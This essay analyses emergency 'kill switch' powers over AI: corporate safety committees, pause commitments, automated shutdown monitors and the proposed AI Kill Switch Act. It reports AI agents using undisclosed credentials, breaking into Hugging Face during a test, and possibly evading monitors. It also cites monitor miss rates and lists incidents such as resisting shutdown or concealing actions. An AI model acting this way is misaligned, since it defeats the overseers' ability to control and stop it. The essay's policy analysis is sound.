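# Break-the-glass emergency powers over AI, and the case for not building the most dangerous capabilities

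## What a break-the-glass power is

A break-the-glass power over artificial intelligence (AI) is a drastic control over its development or use, kept in reserve for an emergency. For example, a government might have the power to order a company's AI model offline, or a company's board might have the right to halt a release. Interest in such powers rose sharply in 2026. After a summer of "rogue" AI incidents, half of US adults told pollsters that AI development should pause (Klaassen and Frazier, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, 2026), and politicians in Washington and California proposed what most people now call "kill switches".

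An official with a break-the-glass power might have to decide at eleven at night whether to shut down an AI model that millions of people use. Engineers at the company that runs it think the model has been collecting passwords on other firms' networks, but a second team thinks the logs show a harmless bug. Switching the model off would also disable hospital scheduling software, fraud checks at banks and many small businesses that depend on it. The official risks a false alarm by ordering the shutdown and a missed emergency by waiting. Something like this happened on Friday, June 12, 2026, when a US Commerce Department letter reached the AI company Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and, as Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the company withdrew its two newest and most powerful models from all users within hours.

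### From fire alarms to hospital records

Early manual fire alarms needed only one motion to set them off, so an accidental knock could empty a building. Some makers added a pane of glass that the user had to break first. Forcepoint's *In Case of Emergency*, a guide from a computer-security vendor, traces the computing term to these alarms and notes that an accidental knock would not be hard enough to break the pane. The glass also stays broken, so everyone can see that somebody raised the alarm, and that person may have to explain why.

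Hospitals borrowed the idea for their computers. Record systems normally restrict which staff can open which patients' files, which can be dangerous in an emergency, for instance when an unconscious patient arrives and nobody on duty has permission to see the patient's allergies. NEMA/COCIR/JIRA's *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from three trade associations of medical-equipment makers, set out a form of emergency access for when the normal login fails. In US health-privacy law, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* (2009) requires organisations that keep electronic health records to establish procedures for obtaining the necessary ones during an emergency.

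*A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual design, which lets a clinician override the normal limits in a true emergency. The clinician has to give a justification, but the hospital doesn't judge the emergency in advance. The software logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it afterwards.

That trust can weaken when overrides become routine. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs from a hospital that relied heavily on overrides and found the overrides too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian figures showing that some 12,300 staff, about 45 percent of users, had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. When breaking the glass has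 no downside for users, it becomes the usual way to get access, and a reviewer with tens of thousands of overrides to check has little chance of finding the improper ones.

In computer security, an emergency account with permanent, sweeping access is an attractive target for attackers. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) therefore recommends emergency accounts that have no standing permissions and can only request temporary ones, with several people approving each request and an immediate alert to the security team. Any mechanism that can shut down a widely used AI system carries the same risk, since whoever steals it can cause an outage.

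By September 2026, Hall had applied the phrase to AI, describing a shutdown mechanism in *What even is an AI kill switch?* as a way to break the glass in an emergency. A clinician who breaks the glass gains access to a record, but an official who does so over AI takes a system away from everyone using it. The disruption falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision, which is a reason to be stricter than hospitals have been about when the power applies and who checks its use.

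### Five features, and some test cases

A break-the-glass power has five features:

1. It stays in reserve. Other rules do the daily work, and in a normal year nobody uses it.
2. It is drastic, going well beyond a fine, a warning or a request for information.
3. It has a trigger, meaning an event or finding that entitles the holder to act. The holder is the person or body with the right to give the order.
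4. It is limited in time. The order lapses on a date, or once some stated condition is met, unless the holder can justify extending it.
5. Somebody reviews its use afterwards, preferably somebody other than the holder.

An emergency stop is the use of such a power to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system or its development. It will often be the last step in a graduated response, a series of measures running from mild to drastic. Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells a product named "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, one AI agent or a customer's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Of these, only halting an entire account looks much like using a break-the-glass power, since the others are closer to routine maintenance.

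Trading halts on stock exchanges clearly fit the definition. In the United States, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally stops share trading across the whole market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The halt is rare and drastic, has a published trigger, and expires by itself. After it was triggered four times in March 2020, exchanges and regulators studied how it had performed. Unusually, no one has to decide anything on the day, because the people who wrote the rule decided years earlier when trading would stop.

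The emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor also qualifies, although it ends when a condition is met rather than at a set time. When instruments show power or pressure outside safe limits, control rods drop into the core within seconds and stop the chain reaction. Operators can also trigger the shutdown manually. The reactor stays down until staff have found the cause and cleared the plant to run again. Stopping it does not end the danger, because the fuel keeps giving off heat and needs cooling for a long time. Similarly, an AI model that a company has switched off still exists on disk, and perhaps elsewhere.

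A routine licence refusal is not a break-the-glass power. It may do the applicant great harm, but deciding applications is part of an agency's daily work and does not require an emergency.

Product recalls are a borderline case. A recall of cars with faulty brakes has a trigger and can be very disruptive, but it is a normal tool of safety regulation, because carmakers and regulators run recalls all year round and a defective part doesn't become acceptable after a set period. An overnight order pulling a medicine from every pharmacy while laboratories test it for contamination would qualify as a break-the-glass power, because it is exceptional and provisional.

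A permanent ban belongs with non-development, the decision not to create a given capability at all, rather than with break-the-glass powers. It is drastic, but it applies from the first day, needs no trigger and never lapses.

### What there is to stop

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour depends on their weights, which Rozenshtein describes as the billions of numbers that make up a model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. To train a model, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of chips, often for weeks or months, and adjusts the weights until the model's outputs improve. Inference is running the trained model, which happens every time a user types a question. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

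*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a model takes far less computing than training it. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites that could have produced it, which matters for anyone hoping to shut it down.

Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by the public, paying customers or the developer's own staff. Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and cannot then retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

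*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out tasks with many uncertain steps, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, taking actions on the web or handing work to other agents. Withdrawing a faulty chatbot cuts off its answers, but withdrawing an agent may also interrupt a payment or a software repair halfway through, and the agent may already have left programs running on other people's machines.

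Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend and they cannot readily stop it. Experts disagree about how severe the situation must be before the term applies. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), reserved the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* complained that in practice the term covers everything from a chatbot that gets around a safety rule to a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown while gathering resources worldwide. (Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, though legal definitions differ.) *Signals in the Noise* concludes that loss of control is a matter of degree. That seems right, but it makes a trigger hard to draft, because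 a trigger needs a clear threshold. Colgan and colleagues usefully separate loss of control from criminal misuse and ordinary breakdowns, where the authorities can order an owner to act.

An order to stop can come at different stages of a model's development and use. In the most familiar case, the developer shuts off inference for a deployed model, and users lose access immediately. The weights still exist, so the developer can restore the service if the alarm proves false, but anyone who has stolen a copy can also run the model.

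Stopping a training run disturbs far fewer people. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals and can usually resume from one, so they mainly lose time. It is hard to know when to stop a run, because nobody has yet seen much of what an unfinished model can do. Waiting for deployment is also risky. Colgan and colleagues report signs from testing that agents may be able to evade monitoring, and note that agents have already acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

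A developer can also choose not to build the capability at all. Then there are no weights to steal, no customers to cut off and no ambiguous logs to interpret in an emergency. But nobody benefits from the capability either, and there may be no way to learn whether the fear was justified.

### Three meanings of "kill switch"

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that a factory's kill switch is one big switch that shuts off every machine in the building, but that for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". A large AI system runs across many computers, so, as Axios puts it, there is no single plug to pull. The term also causes confusion because people use it for a technical means of stopping a system, for the legal right to order a stop, and for the decision to give the order.

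The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) uses the term for a technical mechanism, an emergency shutoff for frontier models that one proposal under consideration would require companies to develop. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches* (2026), also start from the technical sense, a system for rapidly shutting down processes that seem to be contributing to harm, like those already used in chemical plants and refineries. They then note that some proposals would go further and authorise government officials to order its use. A legislature can grant that legal right without anyone having built the mechanism. Rozenshtein, by contrast, applied the phrase to the effect of the June 2026 order, a legal command from the government that the company carried out on its own servers without any special device.

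Having one of these does not mean having the others. A power company can physically disconnect a data centre, but Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut its electricity. Conversely, an official with an unquestionable right to order a shutdown may need a cloud provider or network operator to carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues stress that whoever has technical control may be neither the developer nor the owner of the system.

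A company running its own model on its own servers can shut it down, and normally has the right to, but may still not do so. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", but that the incentives work against using one, because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. Nitzberg worried that people would have to decide before they had all the information. One remedy is to settle part of the decision beforehand. OpenAI adopted a procedure for this after its agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An automated monitor alerts staff to behaviour that looks dangerous. According to Axios, the responders must then pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

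### The dispute

People who favour emergency stops generally start from uncertainty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A power held in reserve seems to avoid both problems, because developers can keep building, the public gets the medicines and the software, and the drastic measure is used only when there is some evidence to justify it.

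Advocates of non-development reply that, for the most dangerous capabilities, the evidence may arrive at the same time as the damage. An emergency stop works only if a usable mechanism, a lawful order and a person willing to give it are all available within the same few hours, possibly while the system is deceiving the people in charge. These advocates therefore think it wiser never to create the capability. A bill along these lines, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Klaassen and Frazier cite it as a sign of lawmakers' alarm. Critics answer that non-development gives up large benefits to avoid a danger nobody has yet observed at full scale, and that it protects no one if a rival builds the capability anyway.

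A person can hold both positions, supporting emergency stops for most AI but opposing the development of a short list of capabilities. The camps disagree about how reliably an emergency stop must work before it is reasonable to build something that depends on it, and about whether any stop available today comes close to that standard.

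## Stopping powers inside AI companies

The fastest emergency stop is usually the one the developer orders, but a developer has commercial reasons not to order it. Some developers have therefore given a say to people with less to gain from the next release, who sit on safety committees, boards of directors or, at Anthropic, an outside trust. Most of these people do the job part-time, though, and they learn of a danger only if somebody tells them.

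### Managers and their advisers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from different departments, evaluates how risky a new model is and whether its safeguards are good enough, then makes recommendations to the company's leaders (OpenAI, 2025). Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, the leaders can approve or reject these recommendations, so the group cannot order a halt itself.

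Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. The board and the trustees normally learn of the decision afterward, when the two executives send it to them with the assessment.

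Speed is a good reason to leave the decision with managers. They can halt a training run the same afternoon, whereas a board may need days to meet and longer to understand the evidence. But a manager who halts a release takes the blame for the delay and may never be able to show that the danger was real. Staff below managers face similar pressure. On June 27, 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the test the agents were taking and advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring.

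### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with authority to delay a release until the company had resolved any safety concerns. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured commitments from OpenAI backing the committee's powers before agreeing not to object to the company's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

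The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the main powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. It can therefore act without a preset trigger, including on concerns that nobody foresaw when writing the thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the business. On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most work) benefits all of humanity. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the business but can attend all its board meetings.

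The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds a contract between the nonprofit and the business that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit must also tell the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, which makes it harder to weaken the committee quietly.

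The committee's power over training is less clear. It oversees both development and deployment, but the only stopping power the undertakings spell out is the power to halt a release. Whether it could suspend a training run presumably depends on what the contract counts as a safety matter, and OpenAI has not published the contract.

In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no pushback. He said its requests for more data had delayed models many other times. This is probably the best public evidence that a stopping power inside an AI company gets used. But as Not For Private Gain points out, the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. The testimony is equally consistent with a week's wait for unfinished tests and a long fight over a dangerous model. If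 the delays were short, the lack of pushback is weak evidence of what would happen in a real emergency.

The committee's independence is also in doubt. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the board of the business, and OpenAI had until late October to name a second. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He replied that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". If that is right, the committee must rely on the people who want to release a model for most of its information about it.

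### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's outside check works mainly through appointments. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, under arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Most trusts serve particular beneficiaries, but the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this one exists to serve the same public purpose as the company. The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain major board actions.

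The trust's main power is that it can generally elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to the company's *Form S-1* (2026). Anthropic filed the form with US securities regulators on October 26 as a step towards selling shares to the public. The trust has no vote on other shareholder matters. A separate special share will give a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, including the election of the remaining directors.

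None of this lets the trustees order an emergency stop. Anthropic states in the filing that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, therefore seems to overstate the trust's power in describing it as able to stop company decisions. To halt a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to do it, or replace them with directors who would. That might work over several months, but it is of little use when an official or engineer must act by morning.

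An empty seat can deprive the trust of its majority. In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The chief executive breaks ties, so if the trust's three directors had voted to halt a release and the other three had voted against, Dario Amodei, a director and the chief executive, would have decided the matter.

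The trust has something close to a veto in one situation. Suppose Anthropic concludes that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry, but wants to proceed largely because its own models add little to the danger that other developers already pose. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the risk report, so the trustees could block the plan by refusing. But this right comes from a company policy, which the board can change after consulting the trustees. The trust's position became somewhat stronger in April 2026, when it gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

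Stockholders may be able to override the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes both Anthropic and the trust's lawyers as acknowledging that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers call this a failsafe against the trustees, which is a reasonable argument because the trustees choose their own successors and could otherwise answer to almost nobody. But it's hard to judge how strong a check the trust is without knowing how many votes would remove it. The override is not in the company's charter, according to loops, who concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

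### The OpenAI board's override in November 2023

The best-known attempt by a board to overrule an AI company's management began on Friday, November 17, 2023, when four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Altman and Brockman were the other two directors. The board's legal position was strong because it governed the nonprofit that controlled the whole company, its duty was to the mission, and investors had no seats on it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

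The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no example. Over the weekend investors pressed for a reversal, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. By Monday more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it though he had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

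The directors who removed Altman weren't trying to stop a model and did not cite a safety emergency, although people often treat the episode as proof that no board can stop an AI company. Emmett Shear, briefly the interim chief executive, said that the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and reached a similar conclusion in March 2024. Two months later, however, Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which is a serious complaint about oversight but does not describe an emergency.

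The staff might have reacted differently to an actual danger. The board asked them to accept the loss of a popular chief executive, and perhaps of a great deal of money, because of an accusation it didn't explain. If the board had shown them logs of a model stealing passwords and asked them to postpone one release, many would probably have agreed. This is a reason to prefer a narrow power like that of the Safety and Security Committee. A body that can act only by dismissing the chief executive will hesitate to do so, and will look reckless when it does.

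The episode shows that a lawful order can fail, even if no court overturns it, when the people it affects can go elsewhere. If the employees had moved to Microsoft, much of the work would have continued there, outside the board's control. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key parties or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. A board could prepare better, for instance by agreeing beforehand who would run the company and what evidence it would show to staff, but it might not be able to do much of this during an emergency.

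Anthropic's staff may not need to threaten to leave. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the securities filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the trust. This is a flaw if the trustees would recognise a danger sooner than the staff would. Employees know the models far better than the trustees do, but they also own shares, which could make them slower to acknowledge a danger.

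### Promises to stop

A company can also set its stopping conditions before it has a valuable model to give up. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and can change them later.

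OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, still contains a promise of this kind. OpenAI is to stop developing a model further once it reaches a "critical" level of capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the first because it omits several commitments, including the promise to stop. The omission matters because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework. OpenAI partly answers this criticism in the newer framework, saying it will keep using the older one, including where its practices go beyond the law.

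The promise was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI made a preliminary finding that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking capabilities. The company paused some training and testing, and announced on August 18 that it would add safeguards and update the *Preparedness Framework*. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run.

This can be read as a success, since a leading developer interrupted expensive work because of a danger it had named in advance. Not For Private Gain is more critical. The framework had never specified which safeguards a critical model would need, so OpenAI had to devise them when it needed them. The company had promised to stop without settling what would allow it to start again, which left the length of the pause almost entirely to its own judgement while every week was costing it money.

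Anthropic, by contrast, withdrew its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The first version, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would temporarily stop training stronger models if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

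Anthropic reasoned that the danger to the public depends on all developers together. If one careful company stopped while the others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that had paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive had told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

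Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that could greatly accelerate research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Neither promise would require it to stop in a close race where at least one relevant competitor lacks strong safety measures.

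Critics object partly because they have lost trust in the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. Critics also ask why others should bind themselves if Anthropic would not. The argument from competition has a problem too, since Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. Semafor reports that one of Anthropic's board members defended the new policy as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In that story, the sailor has his crew tie him up because he knows he will want to steer towards the rocks, and a commitment to pause is meant to guard against the same kind of temptation.

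In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The company has therefore kept its power to stop, but it has given up the general trigger for using it, so a future decision to stop will depend on what its executives think at the time. The critics seem right that this is a substantial loss. Anthropic's reply also has some merit, because a company that expects to break a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to keep it on paper.

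### Automatic shutdown

Under the 30-minute rule OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident, a pause is already the default when staff are in doubt. The company hopes eventually to remove people from the most urgent decisions. On September 2, 2026, it told Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that it was building automated shutdown capabilities (The Next Web, 2026). It plans a graduated response that ends, in severe cases, with a fully automatic shutdown.

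The attraction is speed, because nobody has to wake an executive or find the courage to stop a project that colleagues have worked on for months. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

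An automatic shutdown can respond only to what its monitor detects. Axios reports that Anthropic tested one of its monitors against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, and the monitor never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. Those attacks were designed to be difficult, and monitors may have improved since. But if false alarms keep halting harmless work, engineers will ask for a less sensitive setting, and their managers will have a good business reason to agree.

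So it matters who chooses the settings, and at present OpenAI does. Goryachev, a commentator on the letter, describes the plan as a governance decision as well as an engineering one, because a private company is deciding the conditions for a shutdown. Somebody has to define a severe case, decide which systems the monitor watches and say who may restart them. The Safety and Security Committee's approval right seems to cover all of this, but outsiders cannot check without seeing the contract. OpenAI also did not give Casar and Matsui the logs they had requested from the July incident, a refusal that Casar called "deeply concerning". If the trigger were public, like the one for trading halts, anyone could tell whether a stop came when it should have. Publishing every detail would help a model or an attacker evade the monitor, but OpenAI could show the full rules to an outside body and publish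 a summary.

### Whether warnings reach the people who can act

A committee or board has to rely on employees to report dangers that no monitor detects. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about whether they would. The company announced on October 9 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the violations.

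The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

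Both accounts could be partly true. An AI company has secrets to protect, including security details that would help an attacker, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to do the right thing. Outsiders haven't seen the messages or the rule, so they can't tell whether the dismissals were fair. The dismissals may have the same effect on other employees either way. The three wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That is their impression, and nobody has published evidence measuring the effect. But an employee who doesn't know what colleagues did wrong has an obvious reason to tell an outside investigator less, and perhaps the board too.

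It is also unclear how much OpenAI's committee was told before the dispute. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told it about the earlier failures to contain OpenAI's agents. The company has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. That oversight is useful, but it comes after the point when stopping the work would have helped.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, a board member must be among the possible recipients. The board gets quarterly updates, and the company promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. These arrangements are sensible, but they cover breaches of a policy that no longer includes a general duty to pause, so an employee with an alarming test result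 might have no breach to report.

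## Shutdown powers held by governments

Governments can order a shutdown that a company does not want, and they lose no customers by doing so. But in early December 2026, the United States still had no statute written to let an official take a dangerous AI model offline. The Commerce Department relied on export controls when it moved against two of Anthropic's models in June. The sponsors of a new bill complained in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that the department had to use an export law "awkwardly". Politicians in Washington, Sacramento and London proposed more direct powers during the year, but none has become law. The European Union can already restrict or recall a model, and China can order a company to suspend a service.

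### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It would require companies to keep a working means of shutting down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could order companies to use it.

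The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the going US price for cloud computing. A company must also run the system, or something built on it, and offer it to outsiders through a hosted service or similar means. The company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Anyone who provides a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, so these figures may change.

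The revenue test looks badly drafted. It depends on what a company earned last year from "such technology", and a model released this spring earned nothing last year. A court would probably read the phrase as covering all of a company's models together, since otherwise the newest and most capable models would always be exempt. But a start-up that trained a powerful model with investors' money would still be exempt until its sales grew enough, and a company that kept its best model for its own staff might never be covered. A developer that only publishes weights for download may also fall outside the bill, although the Secretary must consider how companies release their weights when updating the definitions.

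Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference, and it does not mention training. The Secretary may require any "proportionate" action, and these four are only examples, so an order could perhaps cover a training run, though companies would not have been required to prepare for such an order.

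The bill would require the Secretary only to consider a graduated response requirement when writing the rules, although Lieu's office says the bill would establish one. The suggested measures include slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. For a hospital whose scheduling software runs on the model, a tested backup could matter more than anything else in the bill, and it would be better to make it compulsory.

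### What would count as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident", which can take any of four forms:

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
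4. A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second of these requires any harm. The fourth is especially broad, because a coding agent that loosened a permission setting to finish its work might qualify, even if an engineer noticed and reversed the change within a minute. The drafters seem to rely on the word "proportionate" to prevent an absurd response to a small incident. That leaves a lot to one official's judgement, which companies would have trouble predicting.

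In another respect the trigger is narrow. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". A credible risk of one is not enough. The drafters used a forward-looking test for the suggested graduated response, which would apply when there is evidence of a "credible risk", but not for the emergency order. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for empowering the government to act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm, but the text doesn't do that.

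How much this matters depends on the kind of danger. If a deployed model starts hiding its actions from its monitors, the concealment is itself an incident, and the Secretary can act before anyone gets hurt. But if a company discovers that its model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and the model hasn't hidden anything or disobeyed anyone, the Secretary would have to wait for someone to use it. Lieu's office says that the government acted in June because Anthropic's models were so good at hacking, and that the bill addresses this problem. But skill at hacking is not one of the four incidents, so under the bill the Secretary would have had to wait then too.

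There is a reasonable argument for allowing a shutdown order only after an incident has occurred. A court can check whether something has happened, whereas an official who may act on a predicted danger can justify almost anything. A better compromise might allow a short order on evidence of imminent danger, but require a finding that an incident has occurred before anyone extends it.

The bill also excludes whatever happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means provoking a system into misbehaving in order to find its flaws. The exclusion makes sense, because companies would test less if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order. But many dangers first appear during testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during a test at OpenAI, and Lieu's office cites that break-in as a reason for the bill.

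It is unclear whether the bill would have covered that incident. Red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, and the government could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents were on another company's servers. OpenAI could reply that the episode was still part of "structured testing", a term the bill does not define separately. The bill could settle this with one more sentence stating that the exclusion ends when a system leaves its test environment.

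### Orders, appeals and fines

A company that received an order would have to carry it out "as soon as practicable", tell users about it as far as possible, and preserve the weights and the system's records. Investigators could use both to study what went wrong. The company would then confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data.

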